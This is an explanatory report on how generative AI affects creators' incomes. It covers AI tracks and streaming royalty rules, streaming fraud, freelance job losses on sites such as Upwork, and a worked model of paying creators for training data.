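Under pro-rata payment, the duo loses 29 percent of its income even though its only listener has changed nothing. The pool would have to grow from $14 to $19.60 to offset this loss, but Mara still pays $10. On a real service, each additional paid stream of AI music also reduces every other musician's income, though only by a tiny amount. Under user-centric payment, only the musicians Mara plays lose income.

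If the AI tracks had replaced 400 of Mara's plays of the singer, the total would have stayed at 1,000 streams, and the singer would have borne the whole loss under either rule.

In the 100-creator example, the site divided its money equally among all the works. A streaming service instead pays according to the number of plays, so an AI track that nobody plays does not reduce other musicians' royalties. AI's share of uploads is therefore a poor measure of how much income musicians lose.

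### Many uploads, few listeners

The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI uploads. AI tracks made up roughly 10 percent of its daily uploads in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), and 44 percent in April 2026. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer announced that they had reached about 90,000 a day in June, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) still gave nearly 90,000 a day in October, so the growth may have paused, or the company may have repeated its June figure.

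These tracks draw 1 to 3 percent of Deezer's streams. The company judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 percent across its catalogue. It doesn't pay for streams it considers fraudulent.

Other services have found a similar gap between uploads and listening. Oliver Schusser of Apple Music said in April that more than a third of the tracks it receives are "100% AI" but that these tracks get less than 0.5 percent of listening (AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*). At Tidal, 43 percent of the tracks that arrived over 90 days in the autumn were wholly AI-generated, and on 6 November the share passed 60 percent. *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026) quotes a Tidal manager saying that 96 percent of AI songs are never played.

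Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports a study that found almost 40 percent of the music released worldwide in July 2026 used AI. That figure could include songs that people made with some help from AI, whereas Deezer, Apple and Tidal count only wholly generated tracks.

The listening figures are low partly because of the services' choices. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and credits this policy for their small share of listening. In the summer of 2025, before Spotify tightened its rules, an AI project posing as a human band called The Velvet Sundown collected millions of streams within weeks, and its songs appeared in Spotify's personalised playlists (Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026)).

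The figures may also be too low. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 of every 1,000 AI tracks, but a single missed track, if popular, can draw more streams than thousands of obscure ones. A leaked report, described in December by Lee (2026) in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, found that well-known AI artists such as Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue carried no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube.

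Many listeners have AI tracks in their libraries without knowing it. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 percent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no wholly AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October, 57 percent had at least one such track. AI music could still be a small share of their listening, since one track in a library of hundreds is enough to count.

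### How much of the pool AI tracks take

If AI tracks draw 2 percent of streams and the service refuses to pay for 85 percent of those, the remaining 0.3 percent of streams earn about 0.3 percent of the pool. If the service paid for all the AI streams, they would earn 2 percent. The last column assumes that the pool stays the same size and that the loss falls evenly on everyone.

| AI share of streams | Share of those that go unpaid | AI share of the pool | Loss per $1,000 of a musician's royalties |
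|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 0.3% | $3 |
| 3% | 85% | 0.5% | $5 |
| 2% | 50% | 1% | $10 |
| 2% | none | 2% | $20 |
| 3% | none | 3% | $30 |

The table includes a 50 percent row because Deezer's figure is "up to" 85 percent and dates from 2025. Deezer would also have paid royalties on any fraudulent streams it failed to detect.

Musicians are unlikely to share the loss evenly. If the 0.3 percent were all background music that replaced human-made background music, and background music made up 3 percent of all streams, musicians who make background music would lose a tenth of their royalties and other musicians would lose nothing.

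A widely quoted 2024 forecast is far more pessimistic. CISAC, an international confederation of rights societies, commissioned the consultancy PMP Strategy to estimate how much income songwriters and other authors will lose to AI. According to Deezer, which took part, the study found that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028. The forecast assumed that AI-generated music would by then take about a fifth of streaming services' revenue. In that case, a musician would lose about $200 of every $1,000 in royalties.

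For the forecast to hold, AI tracks would have to rise from at most 3 percent of Deezer's streams, most of them unpaid, to a fifth of streaming revenue in about two years. Services have also begun to hide or refuse AI tracks since the forecast appeared. CISAC's members are seeking payment from AI developers, so they benefit from a high estimate. But creators also earn money outside streaming, and an advertiser who generates a jingle with AI no longer pays a composer. The forecast could be far too high for streaming but more accurate for commissioned music.

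### Streaming fraud

People who upload AI songs can also fake the listeners. Yu (2026) recounts in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* that Michael Smith uploaded AI-generated songs and had thousands of bot accounts play them. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 and said he had collected more than $10 million in royalties.

A generator helps with this kind of fraud by supplying enough songs to spread the fake plays thinly. A million plays of one unknown song look suspicious, but 100 plays of each of 10,000 songs look normal for little-known music. Deezer believes that most people who upload AI tracks intend fraud. Tidal's finding that 96 percent of AI tracks have no plays makes this less certain, because a track earns a fraudster nothing until a bot plays it. However, distributors usually send a track to many services at once, so the fake plays may have happened on other services.

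AI tracks also account for only part of the fraud. If they draw 3 percent of Deezer's streams and 85 percent of those are fake, then fake streams of AI tracks make up about 2.6 percent of all streams, compared with 8 percent for fraudulent streams overall. The rest of the fraudulent streams went to tracks that Deezer had not identified as AI-generated.

Pro-rata payment makes bots profitable. If a subscription costs $10, of which $7 enters the pool, and real subscribers each play 700 tracks a month, a stream earns 1 cent. A bot account that costs $11 a month, including $1 for software, and plays 2,800 tracks undetected brings in about $28. Under user-centric payment, the fraudster would get back only the account's own $7 and lose $4.

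Yu nevertheless defends pro-rata payment, using a model in which musicians decide whether to buy fake accounts. Cheating doesn't pay for anyone as long as

fake streams per bot ≤ average streams per real user × (1 + ξ / (1 − d))

where ξ is the loss on a fake account as a fraction of what it adds to the pool, and *d* is the smallest musician's share of real streams. In the example ξ is 4/7, or 0.57, and *d* is practically zero, so the limit is 1,100 streams a month. If the service reliably catches every account that plays more than that, a bot can't earn back its $11. The least popular musicians are the first to cheat when detection is weaker, because a fake stream also reduces the value of a musician's genuine ones.

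Yu also proves that fraud cannot grow without limit. Each fake stream lowers the payment for every stream, until a bot no longer covers its cost. If each bot gets 2,800 undetected streams and there are many small cheaters, fraud stops growing when a stream earns 0.39 cents instead of 1 cent. By then fake streams outnumber real ones by more than four to one, and an honest musician has lost 61 percent of her income. So pro-rata payment resists fraud only if detection is good.

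In Yu's model, fraud can make payment fairer in the sense that the lowest earner gets more. On a large service, however, the lowest earner has almost no real listeners and, in this model, is one of the cheaters.

A service could also combine the two payment rules. In the example, bots are unprofitable if the service distributes at least 81 percent of the money by the user-centric rule.

At the end of 2023, Spotify announced that a track would need at least 1,000 streams in a year to earn anything. Yu argues that this can leave everyone worse off, because cheaters buy extra fake streams to reach the threshold. But Yu treats each track as a separate artist, which leaves out the advantage of having thousands of songs. Someone who spreads a million plays evenly over 10,000 AI songs would earn nothing under the rule. To get paid for every play, they would have to use at most 1,000 songs, each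 of which would be easier to spot. The rule also takes money from human musicians with very few listeners.

Apple Music withholds cheaters' royalties and also fines them. In 2025 it refused to pay for two billion fraudulent streams, worth about $17 million (Ross, 2026, *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion “fraudulent” music streams last year*). In February 2026 it doubled its fines, which now range from 10 to 50 percent of the sum involved (iDrop News, *Two Billion Fake Streams*). Schusser credits the penalties with cutting fraud by 60 percent over time, but Apple can only count the fraud it detects (Hypebot, *Apple Music has good and bad news about AI music*).

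### Labels, exclusion and bans

By December 2026 the main services had adopted quite different rules:

| Service | Music or artists covered | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Wholly AI-generated tracks | Labels them, never recommends them, and deletes those linked to fraud or unplayed for six months |
| Tidal | Wholly AI-generated recordings | Stopped paying royalties in July; removes them from 9 December |
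| Apple Music | Music with a "material portion" made by AI | Requires a tag and plans a visible "Made With AI" label |
| Spotify | Artists with AI-generated identities | Labels them and keeps them out of recommendations |
| Bandcamp | Music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI | Bans it |

Tidal plans to delete 29 million songs. Giella quotes the company as saying that musicians should not find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for". If 96 percent of those songs have no plays, deleting them will barely change royalties, but it may make human musicians easier to find.

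Most musicians who use AI use it for part of the work, and the rules treat them very differently from people who generate whole recordings. Tidal still accepts AI-assisted tracks. In its *AI Policy*, written before the ban, Tidal said it acted only on wholly generated recordings because detectors were not reliable enough for the rest, and that it would extend its rules as detectors improved. It took no action over AI-generated compositions, so a singer who performed a song written by AI was unaffected.

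Under Apple's broader rule, a singer who uses a generated backing track may have to carry the same label as someone who typed one sentence and uploaded the result. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that the wider industry is developing separate "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" labels, which would distinguish the two cases.

According to Fortune's *Spotify asks creators to label songs when they're AI generated* (2026), Spotify's label concerns who the artist is more than how the songs were made. Xania Monet, for example, is an avatar created by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, who writes the words and uses the music generator Suno to turn them into R&B songs. Monet has appeared on the Billboard charts and has a multimillion-dollar record deal. Spotify's label would probably apply to her, but perhaps not to a poet who released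 similar songs under her own name and photograph. Tidal would probably remove the songs in either case, because it judges the recording, not the words.

AI labels can drive listeners away from musicians who use AI. In the Ipsos survey for Deezer, which Wendel describes, 45 percent of 9,000 people in eight countries found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks. For a full track with little human involvement, 54 percent found it unacceptable. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2* reports a German study which found that people would pay less for AI-generated music than for human-made music, although fans of electronic music were largely indifferent. Musicians therefore have a reason to hide their use of AI, and a rule like Apple's depends partly on record labels and distributors to disclose it, some of which may not know how much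 AI their artists use.

A smaller risk for musicians who don't use AI is that a detector will mistake their work for AI. Deezer says this happens to fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks, but if it receives 90,000 such tracks a day, that could still mean up to nine mistakes daily. A wrong label is embarrassing, but under Tidal's ban a mistake could remove a song from the service until somebody reviews it.

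### What musicians receive

None of these companies has published what individual musicians earned before and after AI tracks arrived, so the best available evidence about incomes is AI tracks' share of the royalty pool, which suggests small losses. If AI tracks took 0.3 percent of the pool, a musician who earned €10,000 a year from streaming would lose about €30. Most of the musicians in Prey and de Rijk's survey earned less than €10,000 a year from all their music.

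Record contracts affect musicians' incomes much more than AI tracks do. Three musicians in the Netherlands sued Universal Music Group, which was paying them 20 percent of its income from their streams and downloads, and asked for at least 50 percent. The court held them to their contracts in 2025, Wolters Kluwer reports. On those terms, a musician gets $200 of every $1,000 the label earns from her streams. AI tracks taking 0.3 percent of the royalty pool would cost her 60 cents of that, while a 50 percent share would bring her another $300.

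## Freelancers whose clients can use the same tools

Musicians on streaming services compete with people who upload AI tracks. Freelance writers and designers also compete with their clients, who can use the same AI tools to do the job themselves. Much freelance work passes through sites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com, where clients post jobs with budgets and choose among bids from freelancers around the world. These sites keep records of posts and contracts, so researchers could look for the effects of AI within months of ChatGPT's release.

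### How the client's alternative lowers the price

Suppose a finished logo is worth $16 to a shop owner, and a designer won't make one for less than $4. If they split the difference, the price is $10. Then the owner learns that making a logo herself with AI would leave her $10 better off, after allowing for her time and the poorer result. She will now pay the designer at most $6, because at any higher price she would do better making it herself. If they again split the difference, the price is $5, half what it was, even though the owner still hires the designer and doesn't use AI.

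If making her own logo with AI would leave the client more than $12 better off, she would pay a freelancer less than $4 and the job would disappear. So AI can remove some jobs and lower the price of others, but counts of job posts reflect only the removals.

The owner's belief about what AI can do matters as much as what it can actually do. A designer who suspects the owner couldn't make a usable logo with AI could refuse the lower price, but on a site with many bidders, someone else would probably accept it.

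When clients do the work themselves, they keep the savings and no other seller gains the lost sale. In the 100-creator example, this lowers total spending, which hurts both adopters and non-adopters.

### The first losses

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied 1.39 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed freelancing site. They sorted the posts by the skills clients asked for, and used data entry, audio and video jobs as the comparison group because they expected AI to affect these less. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 percent relative to that group. Posts for image work fell by 17 percent after the release of image generators such as Midjourney.

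| Type of job | Change in posts |
|---|---|
| Writing | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% |
| Graphic design | −18% |
| 3D modelling | −16% |
| Engineering | −10% |

Job posts fell more in categories that people more often searched for on Google together with "ChatGPT", which supports the view that AI caused the drop. ChatGPT can also do some data entry, so the true losses may be larger. But only about a quarter of posts led to a hire, so a drop in posts doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in jobs.

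Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in writing, editing and proofreading started 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less than those in less affected occupations. Designers, image editors and artists had almost the same losses after image generators arrived.

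The 2 percent figure probably understates the fall in jobs. A freelancer on the site starts a job only once every two or three months, and the formula Hui and colleagues use to handle the many months with no new job makes percentage changes look smaller. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth.

Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past jobs, past income, ratings, hourly rates and other measures of quality, and found no sign that better ones lost less. In their Brookings summary, *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they write that experienced freelancers with higher prices were hit especially hard, though in the paper itself they call this evidence suggestive. Less skilled freelancers may have gained more from using AI themselves. Experienced ones also kept their prices high when a cheap alternative appeared.

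*Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) divides job posts on another large site into 116 skill groups, separating skills that ChatGPT could replace from those it complemented or didn't affect. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent compared with what earlier trends predicted, and most sharply for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24 percent, and demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled. Total demand on the site also rose, but only because of skills that ChatGPT complemented or didn't affect. The paper dates from 2024, so it covers at most the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

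### How things stood in 2025 and 2026

The losses have grown since then. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, translators, whose occupation was the most exposed to AI, had 7.0 percent fewer contracts than they would have had in an unexposed one. In the last four quarters of the study period, the gap was 9.6 percent.

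These figures also probably understate the losses, because the study leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026. The exposure scores measure what language models can do, so photographers and music producers count as almost unexposed. If they lost work to image and music generators, comparing translators with them understates the translators' loss.

Siddiq and Zhang argue that AI is making freelancers interchangeable to clients. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with strong profiles got far more contracts than others. This advantage shrank about 6 percent more in the occupation most exposed to AI than in an unexposed one, and 10 percent more in the last four quarters. In those quarters, demand also shifted towards freelancers who charged less, though the shift over the whole period could be due to chance.

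They also estimate that profile information, such as education and ratings, became 7.8 percent less important in predicting who got contracts, while price became 1.1 percent more important. The profile estimate is harder to interpret because a profile also reveals a person's occupation. If the word "translator" in a profile now predicts fewer contracts, the method counts that as the profile becoming less important.

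Clients' spending points the same way. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from Ramp, a company that handles businesses' payments and employs Stevens. More than half of the firms that used freelance sites in early 2022 spent nothing on them in spring 2025. Some would have stopped anyway, since a firm that needed a logo in 2022 may not need another. Stevens has no earlier period for comparison to show how many firms usually stop.

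Firms that had relied most on freelancers spent only about 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance sites. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more. Neither figure includes the time the firms' own staff spent doing the work. Stevens notes that the firms most reliant on freelancers had spent unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so some of the later drop may have been unrelated to AI.

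*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, has the newest figures. Both companies benefit if freelancers and AI complement each other, but the report still shows that job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall from early 2023 to early 2025. The table shows how the mix of posts changed after that.

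| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.6% | 10.5% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.2% | 1.1% | −11% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.5% | 0.4% | −20% |
| Content writing | 1.8% | 1.3% | −31% |

Content writing's share of Upwork posts fell by nearly a third in one year, long after the first shock. Graphic design's share has held steady, but if Upwork has fewer posts overall, that still means fewer design jobs.

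Chin and colleagues also compared how common 63 types of work were in ChatGPT conversations with their share of Upwork posts in early 2023. In 43 of them, work that was more common in ChatGPT conversations than on Upwork lost share on Upwork, or work that was less common gained share. The other 20 went against this pattern, so substitution explains only part of the change.

### The adoption bind

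*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports how freelancers themselves see the change, which none of the studies above shows. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 reported both.

Eleven of the 16 freelancers thought that AI would mainly replace other people, such as beginners, freelancers in other fields or those who did only basic tasks. They saw using AI and learning new skills as the way to stay safe. But their competitors and clients had the same tools, which made the work look easy and lowered what clients would pay for it. Hasan calls this the *adoption bind*. It resembles the farmers' treadmill, except that here the customers also have the new technology.

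One freelancer described a community where nobody would design a logo for less than $5 until people began charging $1, $2 or $3. Another, who does search engine and social media marketing, said clients offered her less and told her, "I can do this with AI, too." As in the shop owner's case, the clients didn't have to use AI to get a lower price.

The interviews show how such a bind could work, but they can't show how common or how strong it is. Only three people described pressure on prices directly, and their accounts of clients' reasons are second-hand. Twenty-five of the 30 participants were students, and Hasan recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Nobody said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and the man who described the logo prices blamed inexperienced freelancers first and AI second. Hasan proposes to test the idea by tracking what clients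 offer for the same type of task over time.

### Better hourly pay and a smaller income

In an invented example, the price of a job falls from $10 to $5, and AI cuts the time it takes from five hours to one. A freelancer who uses AI now earns $5 an hour instead of $2. One who doesn't still needs five hours, so their hourly pay falls to $1. But if they each get the same number of jobs as before, both lose half their income.

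| | Monthly income | Adopter's hours | Non-adopter's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 20 jobs | $200 | 100 | 100 |
| After AI, 20 jobs | $100 | 20 | 100 |
| After AI, 30 jobs | $150 | 30 | 150 |
| After AI, 40 jobs | $200 | 40 | 200 |

The adopter needs 40 jobs a month to earn $200 again, and can do them in 40 hours. A non-adopter would have to work 200 hours for the same money.

The adopter stuck at 20 jobs has gained 80 free hours, which are worth a lot to a student with exams and much less to someone supporting a family. Eighteen of the people Hasan interviewed supported their families fully or in part.

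Spare hours also make competition fiercer. If 100 freelancers each used to do 20 jobs a month, 20 adopters working 100 hours each could now do all 2,000. Each adopter would earn $500 and the other 80 freelancers would earn nothing, which explains why a freelancer might adopt AI even while expecting it to ruin the market.

### Whether cheaper work brings more jobs

Total spending in this example would stay the same only if the number of jobs doubled. On the Chinese commission site, orders for anime characters more than tripled after the price fell. But for the freelance work most exposed to AI, Demirci and colleagues found fewer job posts, and Siddiq and Zhang found fewer contracts. If the number of writing jobs in the example fell by 30 percent, as Demirci and colleagues' estimate for posts might suggest, the average freelancer would have 14 jobs and earn $70.

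Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used posts, bids and contracts from a leading freelancing site between September 2021 and August 2023. In the types of work most exposed to ChatGPT, both jobs and bids fell, but bids fell less, so more freelancers competed for each job. They suggest that a freelancer who can finish a job faster has more reason to keep bidding in a shrinking market. The published version of Demirci and colleagues' paper also reports more competition.

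The evidence for the example's claim about prices is weaker, because none of these studies follows the price of the same task over time. Average prices could be misleading because the mix of jobs changes, as on the Chinese commission site. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which the jobs that remained in categories exposed to AI were more complex and paid more.

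Freelance sites also cover only part of creative work. Makridis found little sign of lower earnings among US artists more exposed to AI, but wrote for the Association for Cultural Economics International that the first effects may appear in hiring, contracting and bargaining before they reach wages. Such changes would be easiest to see on freelance sites.

### Beginners

Siddiq and Zhang found that experts lost some of their advantage and cheaper freelancers gained. These results don't show whether newcomers find work, because the sample contains only people who had at least one contract in 2022 and nobody who started after ChatGPT's release.

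Other evidence suggests that newcomers are finding it harder to get work. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for novices generally declined even in the skills that ChatGPT complements. The Oxford Internet Institute, where one of the researchers works, reports that demand moved away from experts in the skills ChatGPT can replace. These findings are compatible because a client who needs a simple text may use AI instead of paying an expert, while a client who needs a chatbot wants somebody who has built one before.

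Beginners depend on simple jobs for practice and good reviews as well as money. Suppose a new designer wins one simple job a week, earns a good review for each, and needs ten reviews before clients trust her with bigger projects. That takes her ten weeks. If three-quarters of the simple jobs disappear and just as many people bid for the rest, it takes her 40 weeks. Clients benefit from having experienced designers to hire, but no single client has much reason to pay for a beginner's practice.

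Freelancers may also learn less from the jobs that remain. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients increasingly make a first draft with AI and pay a freelancer to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. Writers who mostly correct AI drafts get little practice at writing. Rajpal points to translation as a precedent, where correcting machine output went from marginal to central. Clients pay less for correction than for translating from scratch, although finding errors in a fluent text can take more care. Rajpal expects AI to take over much of the correcting too.

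This is a position paper that draws on an interview study still in progress, so its prediction is more of a warning than a finding. Some of Hasan's interviews fit the prediction. One web developer said that clients often build 60 to 70 percent of a software project with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it.

AI can also help beginners learn. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers used AI to break new skills into manageable steps and to practise in private, where a mistake would not lead to a bad review. But they had to check what it told them, and they increasingly learned skills that would bring in work soon instead of building skills for the long term.

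### New kinds of work

Optimists reply that AI also creates new kinds of jobs. The growth in chatbot work is one example, and Chin and colleagues offer broader evidence. They compared Upwork posts for jobs that called for AI skills or tools, or involved improving AI output, with other posts for the same type of work in the same month. Budgets for fixed-price projects were 52 percent higher in the AI-related posts. Freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but the hourly rates clients posted were only 1.5 percent higher.

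So the extra money comes mainly from larger projects and hardly from higher hourly pay. A client might want AI-generated video with editing and motion graphics, or a chatbot built into an existing app. Such projects could fill some of the 80 free hours for the adopter in the example.

However, the comparison doesn't follow the people who lost work. A copywriter whose clients now use ChatGPT may not be able to edit video. New niches can also shrink. Between 2023 and 2025, writing content with AI fell as a share of the tasks in AI-related posts, while producing videos and managing social media campaigns grew.

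Liu and colleagues followed individual freelancers and found that many moved into programming once ChatGPT could help them write code. Those who moved did better financially. Programming jobs on the freelancing site paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs. But most of the freelancers who moved already had high ratings and earned more per bid than others, and ChatGPT was also reducing demand for programmers.

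Freelancers who learn a new skill with AI also have to convince clients that they have it. Courses provide certificates and past jobs provide reviews, but learning with a chatbot leaves no such evidence. Imteyaz and colleagues call these skills "invisible competencies". Established freelancers can point to earlier clients, but beginners may need simple jobs to get a first reference, and those jobs are disappearing.

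## Paying creators for training data

Many freelancers have probably helped to train the AI tools that now compete with them, and few have been paid for it. Payment could replace some of their lost income, though it would not bring back their clients. A few companies already pay for training data, and economists have modelled what would happen if platforms had to pay. In one model, payment leads creators to earn more but lose most of their customers.

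### What Shutterstock's fund pays

Shutterstock, a stock image company, sells collections of its contributors' pictures to AI developers and pays contributors part of the money through a Contributor Fund. Since January 2023, contributors have been able to opt out, but only of future datasets.

PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million From its AI Contributor* (2023) gives a median payment of $0.0069 per image, a figure from stock photographer Robert Kneschke. At that rate, someone with 1,000 pictures in the datasets received about $7, and someone with 10,000 received $69. One ordinary $1 sale, as in the example of Ines and Tom, earns as much as the data payments for about 145 pictures.

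Kneschke multiplied the median payment per image by the 615 million images in Shutterstock's library and got a total of about $4.24 million. This estimate is very rough because calculating a total requires the average payment, not the median, and some images may not have been in any dataset. For comparison, Shutterstock's *Turn your creativity into income* puts all payments to contributors since 2003 at over $1 billion, an average of more than $40 million a year.

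Shutterstock's fund pays contributors in proportion to how much of their material is in the datasets, so a near-duplicate earns as much as an unusual picture. Xpiks' *How much exactly and what for does Shutterstock pay contributors*, a company blog post, puts the contributors' share of dataset sales at around 20 percent and calls the conditions "extremely foggy". Contributors can't check their share because they don't see what developers paid. For ordinary downloads, Shutterstock pays them 15 to 40 percent of the price. TurboSquid, the 3D model marketplace, pays sellers from a similar pool every three to six months, according to its *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*.

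Larger sums go to companies. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) notes that OpenAI has reportedly offered $1 million to $5 million a year to license news articles. How much of that reaches journalists depends on their employers.

According to Luo and colleagues, a European Parliament resolution of 10 March 2026 called for creators to be compensated and to have the right to opt out of AI training. The resolution is not legally binding. *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* describes other proposals, including levies and compulsory licences, which would let developers use any work for a set fee without asking permission.

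### Two creators, a line of buyers and an AI

Luo and colleagues model a platform that sells creators' works and also runs a generator trained on them. There are two creators, whom this example calls Lou and Hana. Lou's pictures have quality q_L and Hana's have a higher quality, q_H. Buyers' tastes range evenly along a line from 0, which is Lou's style, to 1, which is Hana's. A buyer at point x gets

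from Lou: q_L − P − x

from Hana: q_H − P − (1 − x)

from the AI: q_AI − P_AI − κ

where P is the price of any creator's picture and P_AI is the price of an AI picture. The further a buyer's taste is from a creator's style, the less the buyer likes the picture. The AI matches each buyer's taste exactly, but prompting it takes some effort, κ. Buyers choose whichever option gives them the most, or nothing if every option is worse than that.

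The AI's quality is a base level plus half the quality of each creator whose work it learns from:

q_AI = q_base + ½ q_H + ½ q_L

With both creators' work, κ is zero. If one creator withdraws, that creator's half disappears, and buyers whose tastes are far from the remaining creator's style must put more effort into prompting.

Creators receive a share α of the revenue from their own sales, D × P, where D is the number of pictures they sell. They also have a cost of staying on the platform, φ × q, which is higher for the better creator. Without payment for data, a creator earns

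α × D × P − φ × q

and has to let the platform train on the work. With payment, the two creators also split a share α of the AI's revenue, and either can refuse to contribute:

α × (D × P + ½ × D_AI × P_AI) − φ × q

The platform keeps the rest. It sets both prices first, then the creators decide whether to stay and contribute, and then the buyers choose.

### The example in dollars

Suppose there are 1,000 buyers a month. Lou's pictures have a quality of $4 and Hana's $7, and a mismatch across the whole line costs a buyer $10. The creators' share is 30 percent, and the AI's base quality is zero, so its quality after training on both creators' pictures is $5.50. Staying on the platform costs Lou $52.50 a month and Hana about $92. These numbers meet the assumptions of Luo and colleagues, whose formulas give the following results, with totals rounded to the dollar.

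| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, with payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a creator's picture | $2.75 | $3.50 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Lou's sales | 125 | 50 | 0 |
| Hana's sales | 425 | 350 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 600 | 925 |
| Lou's income minus costs | $51 | $0 | $711 |
| Hana's income minus costs | $259 | $276 | $812 |
| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,280 | $3,889 |
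| Buyers' consumer surplus | $981 | $625 | $28 |
| Total surplus | $2,349 | $5,181 | $5,440 |

Paying creators for training data doesn't change the AI's quality or cost. It changes only the price of the creators' pictures, which nearly doubles.

### Why the platform protects Lou's sales until it pays him

If the platform doesn't pay creators for training data, it keeps all $5.50 from an AI picture but only $2.45 from a $3.50 picture by Lou or Hana. It would therefore like buyers to switch to the AI, and could push them to by raising the price of the creators' pictures.

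If the platform charged more than $3.50 for Lou's pictures, he would leave. The AI picture costs exactly what it is worth to buyers, so at price P, Lou's customers are the 100 × (4 − P) people who value his picture above P. At $3.50 he sells 50 pictures for a total of $175, and his 30 percent share is $52.50, which just covers his costs. At $3.60 he would sell 40 and receive $43.20. If he left with his data, the AI's quality would drop from $5.50 to $3.50, the platform could no longer sell both AI pictures and Hana's, and its profit would fall from $4,280 to at most about $860. So it holds the price at $3.50. Hana benefits too, because the platform has to charge the same for her pictures.

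When creators are paid for training data, Lou can cover his costs without selling anything. The platform now keeps 70 percent of every sale, so it earns more from one of Hana's pictures than from an AI picture only if hers costs more than $5.50. She sells 100 × (7 − P) pictures at a price of P, so the platform does best at $6.25, halfway between $5.50 and $7. Nobody buys Lou's pictures at that price, but he still gets half of 30 percent of the AI's revenue. That revenue is about $5,088, so he receives about $763.

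Lou could refuse to contribute, but this would not help him. Nobody would pay $5.50 for AI pictures trained on Hana's work alone, and his own pictures would still cost $6.25.

A better AI makes the difference larger. If its base quality rises by $1.50, AI pictures are as good as Hana's, and if the platform pays for training data, she also loses her last sales. Each creator then receives $1,050 a month from data alone. If the platform doesn't pay for data, it charges more for AI pictures but leaves the creators' price and sales unchanged, because it still needs to keep Lou.

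### Who gains and who loses

In the example, payment raises Lou's income by $711 and Hana's by $536. Buyers lose $597 and the platform loses $391, so total surplus rises by $259. The increase comes entirely from better matches. Lou's 50 customers switch from pictures worth $3.75 to them on average to AI pictures worth $5.50. Another 275 customers switch to the AI from Hana's pictures, which they had valued at about $4.88 on average. Some of those 275 liked Hana's pictures better than the AI's, but more of them preferred the AI's.

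Luo and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, paying for training data always raises the creators' incomes and total surplus and always hurts buyers. The platform loses only when the creators' costs are low. If Lou's costs were above about $85 and Hana's rose in proportion, the platform would have to cut its price a lot to keep him, so it would choose to pay for data without any law. A legal requirement therefore changes the outcome only when paying would make the platform worse off.

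### What the result depends on

The platform protects Lou's sales only because he would take his data with him if he left. If it could keep his and Hana's pictures in the training data forever, it would earn the most, $5,500, by selling only AI pictures. It would displace both creators whether or not it paid them, and any payment for their data would be their only income. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that permanent rights would weaken the platform's reason to protect sales. Permanent access may be the more common case, since AI developers keep archives of the data they collect.

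The number of creators matters just as much. Lou's departure costs the platform thousands of dollars because his pictures account for more than a third of the AI's quality. On a site with 50,000 illustrators, no single departure would matter that much, so a platform that didn't pay for training data would have little reason to protect any one person's sales. Each illustrator's share of the AI revenue would also be far smaller than $763.

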